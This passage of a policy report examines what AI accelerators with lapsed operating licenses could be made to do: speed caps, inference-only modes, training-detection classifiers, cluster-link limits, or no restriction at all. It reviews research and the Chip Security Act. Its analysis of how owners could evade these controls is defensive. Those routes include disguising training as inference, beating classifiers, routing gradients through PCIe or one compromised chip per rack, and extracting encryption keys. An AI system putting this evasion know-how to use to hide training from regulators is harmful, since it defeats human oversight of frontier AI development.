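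A cap at 10% is much harder to absorb, because the 100-day run would take 1,000 days. But a large company might not have to buy ten times as many chips to finish on time. Suppose it normally uses a tenth of its chips for frontier training and the rest to serve customers. If the licenses on all of them lapsed and the chips fell to 10% speed, the company could use every chip for the training run and have as much computing power for it as before (own arithmetic). It would have to shut down its services, and it would need fast enough links between all those chips. Most companies would not do this, but a government that considered the model vital to its security might.

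A percentage cap also permits more computing as chips improve. If a future accelerator is ten times as fast as an H100, 10% of its speed is the full speed of an H100. A cap at a fixed speed would avoid this, and it could use thresholds from American export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, 2026, allows the US government to consider applications to export certain chips to China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them. To qualify, a chip must have a "total processing performance", a measure of arithmetic speed, below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

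An H100 is already below these thresholds, because the rule names the more advanced H200 as a qualifying chip and also covers less advanced ones. If a regulator applied the same thresholds to chips with lapsed licenses, an H100 could keep running at full speed. The earlier limits that led Nvidia to design the H20 were much stricter, and a cap at that level would at least slow training considerably.

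The rule is more useful as a model for how to write a cap. It limits both arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, the two quantities in the roofline model, and it requires an independent American laboratory to test samples of the chips before export. A laboratory could test lapsed chips the same way, but it would need to run several kinds of job, because a chip that is slow at training might still generate answers at full speed.

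The rule also limits exports of a given chip to China and Macau to half the number that the maker has shipped to customers for use in the United States, so a buyer can't freely make up for slower chips by ordering more. A speed cap that each chip applies to itself when its license lapses doesn't limit quantity, so a regulator who chose throttling would also need to know how many chips each owner has.

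## The case for allowing inference only

Even a well-chosen speed cap slows people who have never trained a model. An inference-only mode would avoid this by letting lapsed chips run finished models at full speed while blocking new training. A hospital could still use a model to summarize patient notes, and a tax office could still use one to sort its mail.

If chips could still run inference after their licenses lapsed, a regulator could withhold licenses with less worry about disrupting existing services. During a general pause, nobody would have to decide which hospitals deserve an exemption. In a dispute with one AI company, the regulator could stop the company from training its next model without cutting off its paying customers. If a license lapsed by accident, a chip used only for inference would keep working as usual.

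An inference-only mode would do little against theft, because a thief could still run a profitable chatbot. It also makes sense only if the finished models are safe enough to leave running.

### The nearest proposals

No published proposal seems to restrict chips with lapsed licenses to inference, but the parts of such a proposal exist separately. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes the policy argument. It proposes that a coalition of countries ban new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>, while letting people keep using existing AI. Inspectors would start by checking whether chips were running existing models or training new ones, which would at first require physical access to the chips. The coalition would also develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, because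 finer control would let owners do more with their chips under fewer inspections.

The proposal depends on acting before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe when used or automate much of AI development. Once such a model existed, governments would have to control inference too, because an inference-only mode would leave the dangerous activity running.

A short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), comes closest to describing the license itself. It describes a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip and check each job against rules that several governments had agreed on. One possible rule would require a "non-expired license to run computations of a certain size range". Smaller jobs would presumably still run after a lapse, so a limit above ordinary inference and below frontier training would create something close to an inference-only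 mode. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) repeats the idea and says the technology needs further research.

Other proposals call for chips that could never train efficiently. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists such "inference-only hardware" among the tools for a coordinated halt, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends starting work on it early. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes an accelerator with only the few instructions that inference needs, though its purpose is to prevent copying of a model's weights. These chips would lack training functions from the start, whereas an H100 with a lapsed license would still have all of them. Even specialized hardware may not prevent training. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question whether today's inference-optimized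 chips can be used for it.

### Why a chip can't simply refuse to train

Training and inference use the same operation. Suppose one layer of a neural network has its weights in a matrix *W*. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies a batch of inputs *X* by the weights to get the outputs, *Y* = *XW*. Inference repeats this step layer after layer. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to the error. It starts from a matrix *G*, which records how the error would change with each output, and computes two more products (the small *T* means that rows and columns change places):

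- *X*<sup>T</sup>*G* gives the change in the error for each weight.
- *GW*<sup>T</sup> gives the layer before it what it needs for its own backward pass.

A program called the optimizer then uses the first product to adjust *W* slightly. But all three products are ordinary matrix multiplications, and the chip runs them with the same instructions, none of which is specific to training.

Training on a text takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the model on it, because the backward pass has two matrix products for each one in the forward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats this as a physical constraint that no disguise can remove. However, a busy chatbot can also triple a chip's workload.

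The size of a job is also a poor guide to whether it is training or inference. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two operations per weight for each token, a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations. A training step on four million tokens takes 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, but if 10,000 chips share the step, each performs only 2.4 × 10<sup>14</sup>, about as many as one long answer takes (own arithmetic). The memo's size rule would therefore work only if the secure processors could detect that thousands of steps on thousands of chips belonged to the same run.

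### Approved programs and models

The strictest definition of inference is a list of programs signed by a regulator, and a lapsed chip would run nothing else. This would extend Secure Boot from the firmware to every program on the chip. The flexHEG memo describes a suitable component, an "interlock" that makes all instructions pass through the secure processor before they reach the accelerator.

The regulator would have to sign complete programs that take a user's question and return the finished answer. Signing a program that only multiplied matrices would not prevent training, because an owner could call it in whatever order training requires. Complete programs are harder to misuse, but they go out of date. An owner who wanted to fix a security flaw or serve a new type of model would have to wait for another signature. Scientific work such as climate modeling would stop unless somebody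 had submitted it for approval.

The regulator could also approve models. The chip would compute a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight does, and check it against a signed list. This resembles Petrie's suggestion of licenses for particular weights, and the memo's idea of encrypting weights so that only certain devices can use them could serve the same purpose. A hospital that had adapted a public model to its own records would need approval for its version. A list of models without a list of programs would fail to block a lot of training, because the chip could load an approved model, compute changes to it and store them elsewhere.

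Using both lists would block nearly all training on the chip. The chip could still produce rollouts for reinforcement learning elsewhere, because generating text is inference. A regulator would also have to review the software and models of every owner who wanted to keep working after a lapse, which is a lot of administration for a mode meant to avoid case-by-case decisions.

### Weights that cannot change

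A simpler definition relies on the fact that only training changes a model's weights. A chip whose license has lapsed could load a model and then lock the memory that holds the weights. Owners could serve any model they liked, including their own, and the regulator wouldn't need a list of approved models.

The difficulty is that weights are just numbers, and the chip relies on the owner's software to identify where they are stored. Inference also needs writable memory for intermediate results, such as the record of each conversation so far, so an owner could put the weights in that memory and train as usual. Blocking the multiplication of two matrices from writable memory would also block language model inference, which uses this operation to calculate which earlier words matter for the next one.

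Even a perfect lock would not stop low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to customize a model, because LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the add-on might be two 4,096 by 16 matrices, which together have 0.8% as many numbers (own arithmetic). A regulator who cared only about new frontier models might tolerate this, since LoRA adapts an existing model and can't freely change all of it.

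An owner could also save slightly changed weights outside the chip and reload them as a "new" model after every training step. The chip could limit how often it accepts a new model, but this would inconvenience services that switch between many models on the same hardware.

An older proposal, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), would have chips occasionally save snapshots of their memory so that an inspector could later verify that the weights belong to a declared inference job. This would avoid some of the problems of a lock, but it would detect training only after it had happened.

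### Limits that should hurt training more

A designer could also limit something that training needs more than inference does, such as fast communication between chips, instead of trying to identify training. However, a cap on interconnect traffic would block services whose models are too large for one group of chips, and it would not stop training within a group.

Another candidate for disabling is precise arithmetic. O'Gara and colleagues list floating-point and integer units as separate things to meter, so a chip could in principle lose one kind and keep the other. Training adds up many tiny changes, and short number formats can round them away. If a format stores a weight in steps of 0.01, then 100 successive updates of 0.0001 would each be lost, although together they should move the weight by one step. A finished model is less sensitive to rounding because its weights don't change.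 Many owners could convert their models to a short format, but those whose models became less accurate would lose part of their service.

But the cutoff would have to be very low. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* assumes that chips use an 8-bit floating-point format when it estimates the cost of training runs, so a lapsed chip that kept 8-bit floating-point arithmetic could probably still train. Training programs might also keep a more precise copy of the weights on the server's ordinary processor. Removing all floating-point arithmetic would make training much harder, but it would also require changes to most current inference software.

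A third possibility is to shrink the chip's L2 cache, which holds data the chip will soon need again. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani et al., 2026) simulated this on an Nvidia A100. With an eighth of the cache, prompt processing lost up to 80% of its speed, while writing answers hardly slowed. Training also reuses a lot of data, so a smaller cache might slow it in the same way, but these simulations were of inference. Users with long documents would again be slowed along with anyone training a model.

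### Recognizing training from its traces

The remaining definition relies on a classifier, a program that learns from examples to tell training from other work. This approach needs no list of models, and it could avoid disrupting honest users' work if the classifier made few mistakes.

Early interest in classifying workloads came from cloud computing. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud companies could keep records for regulators, verify what customers do and sometimes enforce rules. Rahman and Tajdari point out that such rules fail if a customer can pass off training as something else. Earlier research had mostly dealt with customers who weren't hiding anything, so they set out to test whether classification still works when customers disguise their workloads.

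Their classifier uses nine readings, taken once a second, that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use. It doesn't use the model or its data. They collected about 1,400 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, and developed the classifier over five rounds. In each round they invented new disguises for training, such as mixing it with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining, and trained the classifier on them. To see how it would handle unfamiliar disguises, they left one family of disguises at a time out of the classifier's training and tested it on that family.

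Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current in a GPU's power cable. An inspector can own the probe, so the GPU's operator can't falsify its readings through software. They found training especially easy to recognize from the optimizer update, when the chip spends its time moving data and draws power in a distinctive pattern.

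| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Nine on-chip readings, once a second | Current in the power cable, 10 million times a second |
| Hardware | Nine types of GPU, up to eight GPUs together | One H200 |
| Overall accuracy | 98.2% | 97%, without the disguised runs |
| Detection of unfamiliar disguises | 95.2% on average | At least 99% for three disguises, 48–88% for the fourth |

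In both studies, detection was weakest for LoRA training mixed with large amounts of inference. Gargiulo and Kulp raised their detection rate for it to at least 98% by adding a rule that checks for the brief dip in power during an optimizer update. They wrote the rule after seeing this disguise, so it might work less well against others.

Disguising training also slows it down. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguises reduced training speed by 28.1% to 69.3% compared with ordinary training of the whole model. At those rates, an owner would need roughly 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips to finish in the same time (own arithmetic). Even a classifier that failed to catch disguised training would therefore limit its speed, without slowing honest users.

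Large runs may be easier to catch than small ones. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several GPUs, because traffic between the GPUs provides more evidence. But their largest tests used eight GPUs, far fewer than a frontier cluster has. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a whole data center and finds that an external power meter can detect synchronous training, since the chips alternate between computing and communicating about once a second. Hiding that rhythm would be expensive. A regulator could use such a meter as a backup in case owners got around the restriction on the chips.

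*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) later tested Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on new recordings. The one trained on disguises flagged 100% of legitimate prompt processing as training. The one trained only on honest work flagged 2.4% of legitimate prompt processing but completely missed a training run. The new recordings differed from the originals in several ways, so these results don't refute the earlier accuracy figures, but they suggest that a classifier can fail badly on work it hasn't been fitted to, which is a serious problem for a chip that people will use for years.

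Ansari warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as their computing patterns converge, and that the distinction matters less when models gain capabilities from extra computing at inference time.

### From a warning to a restriction

Most of this research is about detecting training so that somebody can investigate. A chip with a lapsed license would have to act on the result by itself. Rahman and Tajdari suggest combining a classifier that identifies each job with hardware that automatically limits the forbidden ones.

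Errors would then do more harm. Their classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of periods without training. If it judged a chip every 30 seconds, a chip that only served models would trigger about 88 false alarms a day (own arithmetic). The alarms would probably fall unevenly across users, so one hospital might never notice the restriction while another couldn't use its model at all. A designer could require several alarms in a row before restricting the chip, but this would allow short bursts of training.

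Like a license meter, the classifier would need readings that the owner can't falsify. Rahman and Tajdari consider a secure path for those readings essential. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more pessimistic, calling classification from power use and similar signals "likely difficult" against states, though perhaps feasible if inspectors get temporary access to the code.

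Even if the readings were secure, the classifier would be on the owner's premises. Rahman and Tajdari tested evaders who had studied an earlier version of the classifier, a situation they called a disaster for governance, comparable to a company stealing the classifier from the regulator. Detection of unfamiliar disguises fell to between 43% and 87%. The owner of a lapsed chip would normally be in nearly the same position, because they could try one disguise after another and see which ran at full speed. The regulator could release a better classifier, but an owner who had given up on renewing the license would have no reason to install it.

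Nvidia tried a similar restriction in 2021, when it began selling graphics cards that detected cryptocurrency mining, chiefly of Ethereum, and slowed it down while games ran normally. It wanted more of the cards to reach gamers. By 2022, miners could run the restricted cards at full speed. Mining should have been easier to restrict than training, because miners repeat one fixed, public calculation, while training can take many forms. A regulator would have some advantages that Nvidia lacked, because data centers are easier to inspect than homes and a company has more to lose than an anonymous miner. But those advantages come from inspection and the law, and they would be weakest against an owner who has hidden the chips.

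## The case for cutting links between chips

A developer can disguise a training run as inference, but a frontier run still needs many thousands of chips that exchange data quickly. A regulator could therefore limit how many other chips a lapsed chip works with, rather than what it computes. The chip would keep its full speed and could run any program, including a training program, alone or in a small group. It would lose the fast links it needs to join a large cluster.

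Most other work needs few links. A hospital's model for summarizing notes may fit on one chip, and a university laboratory might train its models on eight. A chatbot with millions of users needs many chips, but its owner can divide them into small groups that each run a copy of the model for different users. Those groups exchange almost no data. In frontier training, by contrast, the chips have to keep pooling their results. Some large scientific simulations also spread one job over thousands of chips, so cutting the links would disrupt them too.

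The restriction does little against ordinary theft, since a thief could still rent out the chips in small groups. It does more against a smuggler who supplies a frontier laboratory, because 10,000 chips that can't work together are worth much less to that buyer.

Burga, in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, comes close to combining operating licenses and limits on the links between chips in one rule. Under the American export rules of early 2025, a company in a partly restricted country could import the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year without an export license. Burga would lower this limit to 200 for the less trusted of those countries, but keep it at 1,700 for chips with approved security features. One such feature in the draft rule would throttle chips "by revoking an operating license and bottlenecking interconnect bandwidth", especially if they have been moved to a forbidden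 destination. Burga doesn't specify whether revoking the license should trigger the bandwidth limit.

### From standing limits to a restriction at lapse

O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to limit a cluster, the fixed set and the adjustable cap, and suggest enforcing them with encryption. Kulp and colleagues at RAND introduced the fixed set. In these proposals the limits apply all the time, but a license lapse could also trigger them.

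For a fixed set, the maker assembles a group of chips into a pod. Each chip can exchange data at high bandwidth only with the others in its pod, and its outside connection is so slow that an owner would struggle to combine several pods for large-scale training. The chips stop working if they detect an unauthorized change, such as altered firmware or an extra chip. To apply the bandwidth restriction only at lapse, the maker could store the list of pod members on every chip and have the chip enforce it once its license runs out. Until then, the chip could join a cluster of any size. But owners would have to keep each pod together, because a chip in another server would have none of its permitted partners nearby when its license lapsed.

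An adjustable cap limits how many other chips each chip can communicate with. The chips check one another's cryptographic identities, and only a trusted body such as a regulator can raise the cap. The chips check the cap periodically and restrict or close their connections if it has fallen. This would work well with an operating license, because the license could specify the cap. For example, a license might let a chip communicate with 50,000 others. When the license expired, the chip would fall back to a built-in limit of seven.

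However, the number of direct partners is a poor measure of a cluster's size. Google arranges its AI chips in grids, where each chip links directly only to its nearest neighbors and relays data for the others. A chip might need only four or six partners no matter how large the grid is, so a cap of seven partners would leave the whole cluster working.

*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem in its sketch for flexHEG chips, whose secure processors control everything that enters or leaves the chip. By default, these chips would communicate only at very low bandwidth. To form a faster cluster, they would all have to agree on the complete list of members and check that their combined speed, in operations per second, was below a threshold. Unlike a limit on the number of chips, a limit on speed also doesn't become looser as chips improve.

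Encryption makes such limits enforceable. If a chip encrypts everything it sends, other chips can't use the data without the key. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets out a procedure for forming an encrypted cluster, which in one version works like this:

1. The owner declares which chips will send data to which others.
2. A secure processor at each chip asks an outside authority for permission to send data to the chips on its list.
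3. The authority returns a signed approval and the recipients' public keys. It can attach a time limit or a bandwidth limit.
4. The processor generates a random session key, encrypts it with the recipients' public keys and sends it to them.
5. The recipients decrypt the session key and use it to read the data that follows.

An approval could expire with the operating license. The processor on each chip whose license had lapsed would then generate a new session key and share it only within its own server, so chips elsewhere couldn't read the data it sent.

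*Technical Options* estimates that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic, at 900 billion bytes a second and about 75 operations per byte, would take roughly 3% of the chip's computing power. Dedicated circuits could do this work instead, and the H100 already has them for its PCIe connection. Some network switches would also need their own secure processors and keys, because they combine results from many chips in transit and would have to decrypt the data to do so.

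O'Gara and colleagues leave open which part of the cluster should enforce the limit. Management software can monitor the whole cluster, but an owner might easily tamper with it. Chips and switches may detect only the devices directly connected to them. The chip seems the natural place to enforce a restriction when a license lapses, because it already checks its own license. A switch would need a trustworthy report of license status from every chip.

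### A guarantee for the owner

Petrie and colleagues also propose small clusters as a fallback for owners who distrust firmware updates. The chips they describe would need an update perhaps every three months to keep operating, and owners might fear that each one would bring harsher rules. The interim report therefore suggests letting any chip return to a permanently approved version of the firmware, which might limit only the size of clusters. An owner who rejected an update could then keep running chips in small clusters instead of having them shut down.

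This is nearly the same as an operating license whose lapse cuts the links between chips. Even if the regulator withheld every license, the chip would still run at full speed in a small group. A country that refuses to depend on chips a foreign government can disable might accept that arrangement, particularly if it mainly wanted to run existing models.

But the guarantee would also apply in an emergency. If a model that fits on a small group of chips turned out to be dangerous, the regulator could not use the license to stop anyone from running it.

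### How many links to leave

A designer has roughly three options for a chip whose license has lapsed, from most to least severe. The chip could lose every link to other chips, keep only the fast links within its own server or rack, or keep those plus slow links beyond the rack. Even in the first case, the chip needs its connection to the server's main processor to receive questions and return answers.

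The choice matters for inference because a group of linked chips normally has to hold the whole model in its combined memory. If each weight takes one byte, an accelerator with 80 GB of memory, such as an H100, can hold a model with nearly 80 billion weights. The remaining memory holds the record of each conversation.

Training takes far more memory. With Adam, a common optimizer, a typical setup needs about 16 bytes for every weight:

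- 2 bytes for the weight itself
- 2 bytes for its gradient, the result of the backward pass
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight
- 8 bytes for two running averages based on earlier gradients

An 80 GB chip can therefore train a model with at most about 5 billion weights, and fewer in practice, because intermediate results also take up memory. The table repeats the calculation for larger groups (own arithmetic). The rack figure uses the approximate memory of Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, which links 72 accelerators.

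| Chips with fast links to one another | Combined memory | Largest model they can train | Largest model they can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 80 GB chip | 80 GB | 5 billion weights | 80 billion weights |
| A server with eight 80 GB chips | 640 GB | 40 billion weights | 640 billion weights |
| A rack with 72 newer chips | About 20,000 GB | 1.25 trillion weights | 20 trillion weights |

Cutting every link would therefore also stop inference with the largest models. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 1,000 GB and needs at least 13 of the 80 GB chips. Compressed to half a byte per weight, it would fit on an eight-chip server but would still need seven of the chips to work together (own arithmetic). Losing all links would almost completely halt a company that serves such models, but it might hardly affect a company with smaller ones.

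Petrie and colleagues suggest that the secure processor could lift the limit for a workload that a regulator has signed, such as inference with a model known to be safe. This exception would let the largest services continue, but it would bring back the approval lists that make an inference-only mode laborious.

Leaving the links within a rack intact is a simpler solution. By the table's figures, a rack has enough memory to hold 20 copies of a trillion-weight model for inference, or to train one. Memory alone therefore wouldn't prevent frontier training at this level, but the time required would be an obstacle. A run that occupies 100,000 chips for 100 days would take a rack of 72 equally fast chips about 380 years (own arithmetic). An owner with 1,400 racks couldn't finish much sooner unless the racks could pool their results.

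An owner could also train a larger model than the memory limits suggest by moving the precise copy and the running averages to the server's ordinary memory. Only 4 bytes per weight would then have to stay on the chip, so an 80 GB chip could train a model with up to about 20 billion weights, although more slowly (own arithmetic). A regulator who wanted to prevent small-scale training too would need another restriction.

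"One rack" would be a poor long-term limit, because manufacturers can put more and faster chips into each rack. Petrie and colleagues propose two ways to set a threshold. A regulator could start from the amount of training considered dangerous and choose a group size that makes such a run infeasible even with many groups. The limit would need a cautious margin, since better algorithms will probably reduce the computing needed for a given capability. Or the regulator could base the limit on the unrestricted chips already in the world. If anyone can build a cluster of a certain size from those, a limit below that size would achieve little.

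### Slow links beyond the rack

Some traffic has to leave the rack even if the owner only runs inference. Petrie and colleagues suggest averaging the bandwidth limit over several days, so that an owner can move data quickly at the start and end of a job but can't keep up a fast exchange throughout.

Suppose each rack can exchange an average of 10 million bytes a second with the outside, or about 6,000 GB a week. It could load a new trillion-weight model at full speed and use only a sixth of its weekly allowance. A million tokens of text a second, at four bytes each, would use only 4 million bytes a second. But in a training run where each rack had its own copy of the model, each would have to send about 2,000 GB of gradients at every step. The allowance would cover three steps a week, while an unrestricted cluster might finish a step every ten seconds (own arithmetic).

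A service that handled video would need a higher limit. Backups could also exceed the limit, so Petrie and colleagues would exempt data encrypted so that only the same cluster can read it. The owner could then save work quickly without being able to pass it to another group.

Lapsed racks could also send rollouts for reinforcement learning to a licensed cluster over slow links, because rollouts are often just text.

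The large gap between inference and training in this example also depends on the racks exchanging their gradients at every step. Low-communication training narrows the gap. The H800, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China, provides some evidence of what developers can do with limited bandwidth. O'Gara and colleagues expect progress in decentralized training to weaken limits on cluster size more than it weakens licensing, but a license that only cuts links would be weakened in the same way as those limits.

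### Racks with a mixture of licenses

Limiting links only when a license lapses creates a problem that a standing limit doesn't have, because each license covers one chip and a rack could contain both lapsed and licensed chips. If the lapsed chips kept their fast links within the rack, a licensed neighbor could pass their data to other racks. An owner with 100,000 chips in about 1,400 racks could reconnect the whole cluster by renewing one license per rack, or 1.4% of the licenses (own arithmetic). Sending the traffic of 72 chips through one would slow the job, but the owner wouldn't have to tamper with anything.

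A designer could prevent this by restricting every chip in a rack as soon as one lapsed, but then a clerical error over one chip could disconnect 71 others from a training run. A milder rule would let lapsed chips exchange data only with other lapsed chips. A chip that lapsed by accident would then be isolated until its renewal, which would still interrupt any job that depended on it.

One license for the whole rack would avoid mixed groups of licensed and unlicensed chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) allows for several chips in one tamper-proof enclosure under a single secure processor, which could store such a license. A regulator would issue far fewer licenses, but could no longer make an exception for one chip.

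### Repairs, detours and bridges

O'Gara and colleagues consider failed chips a particular problem for the fixed set. A pod that accepts no new members shrinks with every failure, but if it accepts replacements, an owner might falsely report failures to make the pod larger. They do not settle whether the list of members can be updated securely.

*Technical Options* suggests putting spare chips into a sealed enclosure from the start, so the group can survive a few failures. This is easier in a rack like Nvidia's, where the chips communicate through central switches, than in a grid like Google's, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others. Failed chips are also less of a problem if the set is fixed only after a lapse, because licensed owners could replace chips freely. After a lapse, a regulator could approve a replacement without renewing the license, provided that the old chip's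 identity became invalid.

Another way around the restriction is for a chip to send data to the server's main processor, which forwards it to other chips over the ordinary network. O'Gara and colleagues expect this to make training slower than usual. On an H100, the PCIe connection to the processor carries 128 billion bytes a second, about a seventh of what NVLink carries, according to *Technical Options*.

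O'Gara and colleagues suggest discouraging the detour further by delaying PCIe traffic. But a delay matters less when chips send data in large blocks, so limiting the total volume would probably work better. Encryption alone wouldn't close this route, because the chip has to give the server readable answers, and an owner could send gradients the same way.

The most worrying attack may need only a few compromised chips. An owner could train a copy of the model in each group, on different data, and use one compromised chip per group to bring in the averaged gradients from the others. O'Gara and colleagues point out that this could make evasion much easier than if an attacker had to compromise every device. Under a full halt, an owner who wanted to use 100,000 lapsed chips would have to unlock all of them. If the chips were grouped in racks of 72, compromising about 1,400 might be enough, and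 with servers of eight, 12,500 (own arithmetic). Smaller groups therefore force the attacker to compromise more chips, but they also rule out more inference.

Encrypted links have a related weakness. In the procedure from *Technical Options*, each chip uses the same session key for all its recipients, so an attacker who extracts the key from one recipient can read or forge that sender's messages. The sender could expose forgeries by occasionally using its private key to sign a summary of what it has sent. But signatures would not stop a compromised chip from passing on data it was entitled to receive. The tamper-proof enclosure around the chip is the defense against that, and *Technical Options* concludes that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, at a cost per chip that is hard to estimate.

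## The case for leaving chips fully working

Every restriction, including cutting links, requires a part of the chip that can take functions away from its owner. Some opponents think no chip should contain such a part. Without it, a chip whose license lapsed would keep working at full speed, and the regulator would at most get a report. Officials would deal with the lapse by ordinary means, such as a phone call, an inspection, a fine or a ban on selling the owner more chips.

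### Nvidia's objection

The best-known statement of this position is Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which its chief security officer, David Reber, published in August 2025. He was responding to proposals for hardware that could disable a GPU remotely without its user's knowledge or consent. Reber argues that any such control is a weakness that hackers will look for, whatever its builders intended. He also argues that good security layers protections so that no single failure can bring down a system, while a kill switch creates a single point of failure.

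Reber's example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government could use stored keys to read the encrypted messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the design, and Reber says the mere existence of government access also weakened users' trust.

An operating license differs from the controls Reber describes because the owner knows about it and nobody sends the chip a command to stop. But an attacker could use it against honest owners by blocking renewals or destroying the signing keys. If a hostile state took the license provider offline, every chip would be left without a valid license once its spares ran out.

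The damage from this attack depends on the restriction. Under a full halt, all the accelerators would stop. If lapsed chips lost only their links, large training runs would stop, but many smaller services would continue. If lapses only triggered reports, the regulator would get a flood of meaningless reports, but every chip would keep working. The security argument is therefore strongest against the full halt.

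Reber also lists machines that contain Nvidia GPUs, including CT scanners and air-traffic radar. Most of the license proposals concern data-center accelerators, so a scanner with its own GPU would be unaffected, but a hospital's AI service that runs in a data center might be affected.

Nvidia doesn't object to every limit on a customer's hardware, since its own virtual GPU software already slows machines that have no license. Reber accepts optional software features that the user controls, such as remote wiping of a lost phone, but compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. The virtual GPU limit falls between these cases because customers know about it when they buy but can't simply turn it off. An operating license written into the terms of sale would be similar, though harder to avoid because it would cover the whole chip.

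Some critics also apply the security argument to reporting. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects to a bill whose main requirement was location tracking. A reporting system could leak where a company keeps its chips, or an attacker could forge reports to make an honest company look like a smuggler. Either would do real harm, but less than an attacker stopping the chips.

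### Buyers who suspect a switch

Reber's post also had a commercial purpose. It came after the Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). The accusation concerned the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China. A news report reposted as *Nvidia warns of disaster* quotes the Cyberspace Administration of China as claiming that American AI experts had "revealed" location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia denied the allegations.

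An openly announced license would presumably cause even more trouble than suspicion alone. Foreign buyers might choose chips from other countries, and the United States would then lose the sales and its influence over how those buyers use AI. This trade argument against restrictions fits Ansari's expectation that many states will refuse chips a foreign government can disable.

Nvidia's sales in China can't show how many buyers a license would drive away, because too many other factors affect those sales. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, 2026, but that none had shipped as of that month. Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of its H200 chips to China.

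The Chinese complaint also covered location tracking, so a report-only scheme would not satisfy every buyer. But it would remove the fear that a foreign government might shut down a country's AI services during a dispute.

The other side also has a trade argument. The findings in the *Chip Security Act* (2025), as published by the Office of Rep. Huizenga, predict that security mechanisms would make export controls more flexible and let more partner countries receive larger shipments. A buyer who would otherwise get no advanced chips might accept some monitoring, and perhaps a restriction.

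### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the American bill closest to the report-only position. Its sponsors, the Republican Bill Huizenga and the Democrat Bill Foster, want to stop smugglers from diverting exported AI chips to China. The bill doesn't create an operating license, but it would require some way to check where exported chips are. A chip that failed the check would keep working.

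The bill introduced in May 2025 was more open to restrictions. It called for a later study of further mechanisms, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy said could have included reduced performance or a kill switch. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated June 28 and apparently written for the House defense bill, says that nothing in the act directs the Secretary of Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip work only in permitted places.

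This clause was probably also in the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), a supporter's summary from three weeks before the vote, describes a rule that keeps required mechanisms from affecting how chips function. The committee vote, on March 26, 2026, was 42 to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*.

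Supporters sometimes overstate the clause. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause says only that the act doesn't tell the Secretary to require them. A manufacturer could still build one voluntarily, and another clause in the June text preserves the Secretary's other powers under export-control law.

The June text also lets the Secretary require "enhanced" mechanisms later, after a study that must cover ways to prevent unauthorized use of chips. A license that slowed diverted chips would be one such way. But the Secretary would have difficulty using this act to require one, because the act defines a security mechanism mainly as something that shows where a chip is or that it hasn't been diverted, and slowing a chip does neither.

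The duty to check chips became weaker between March and June. The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". Huizenga's June text requires it only to the extent consistent with the recommendations of an earlier government study. It also lets the Secretary waive requirements that unduly burden American competitiveness, a concession to the trade argument. It doesn't apply to chips in the United States, where a large share of frontier training happens.

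By December 4, 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the annual defense authorization bill, according to unnamed people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. They said the act had undergone "minimal changes". The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on it, so it was unconfirmed whether the kill-switch clause had survived, though it probably had if the changes were minimal.

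The AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 deals with developers' ability to throttle, suspend or shut down the models they run, rather than the chips themselves. A developer that shut down one model could immediately run another on the same chips.

### What a report contains

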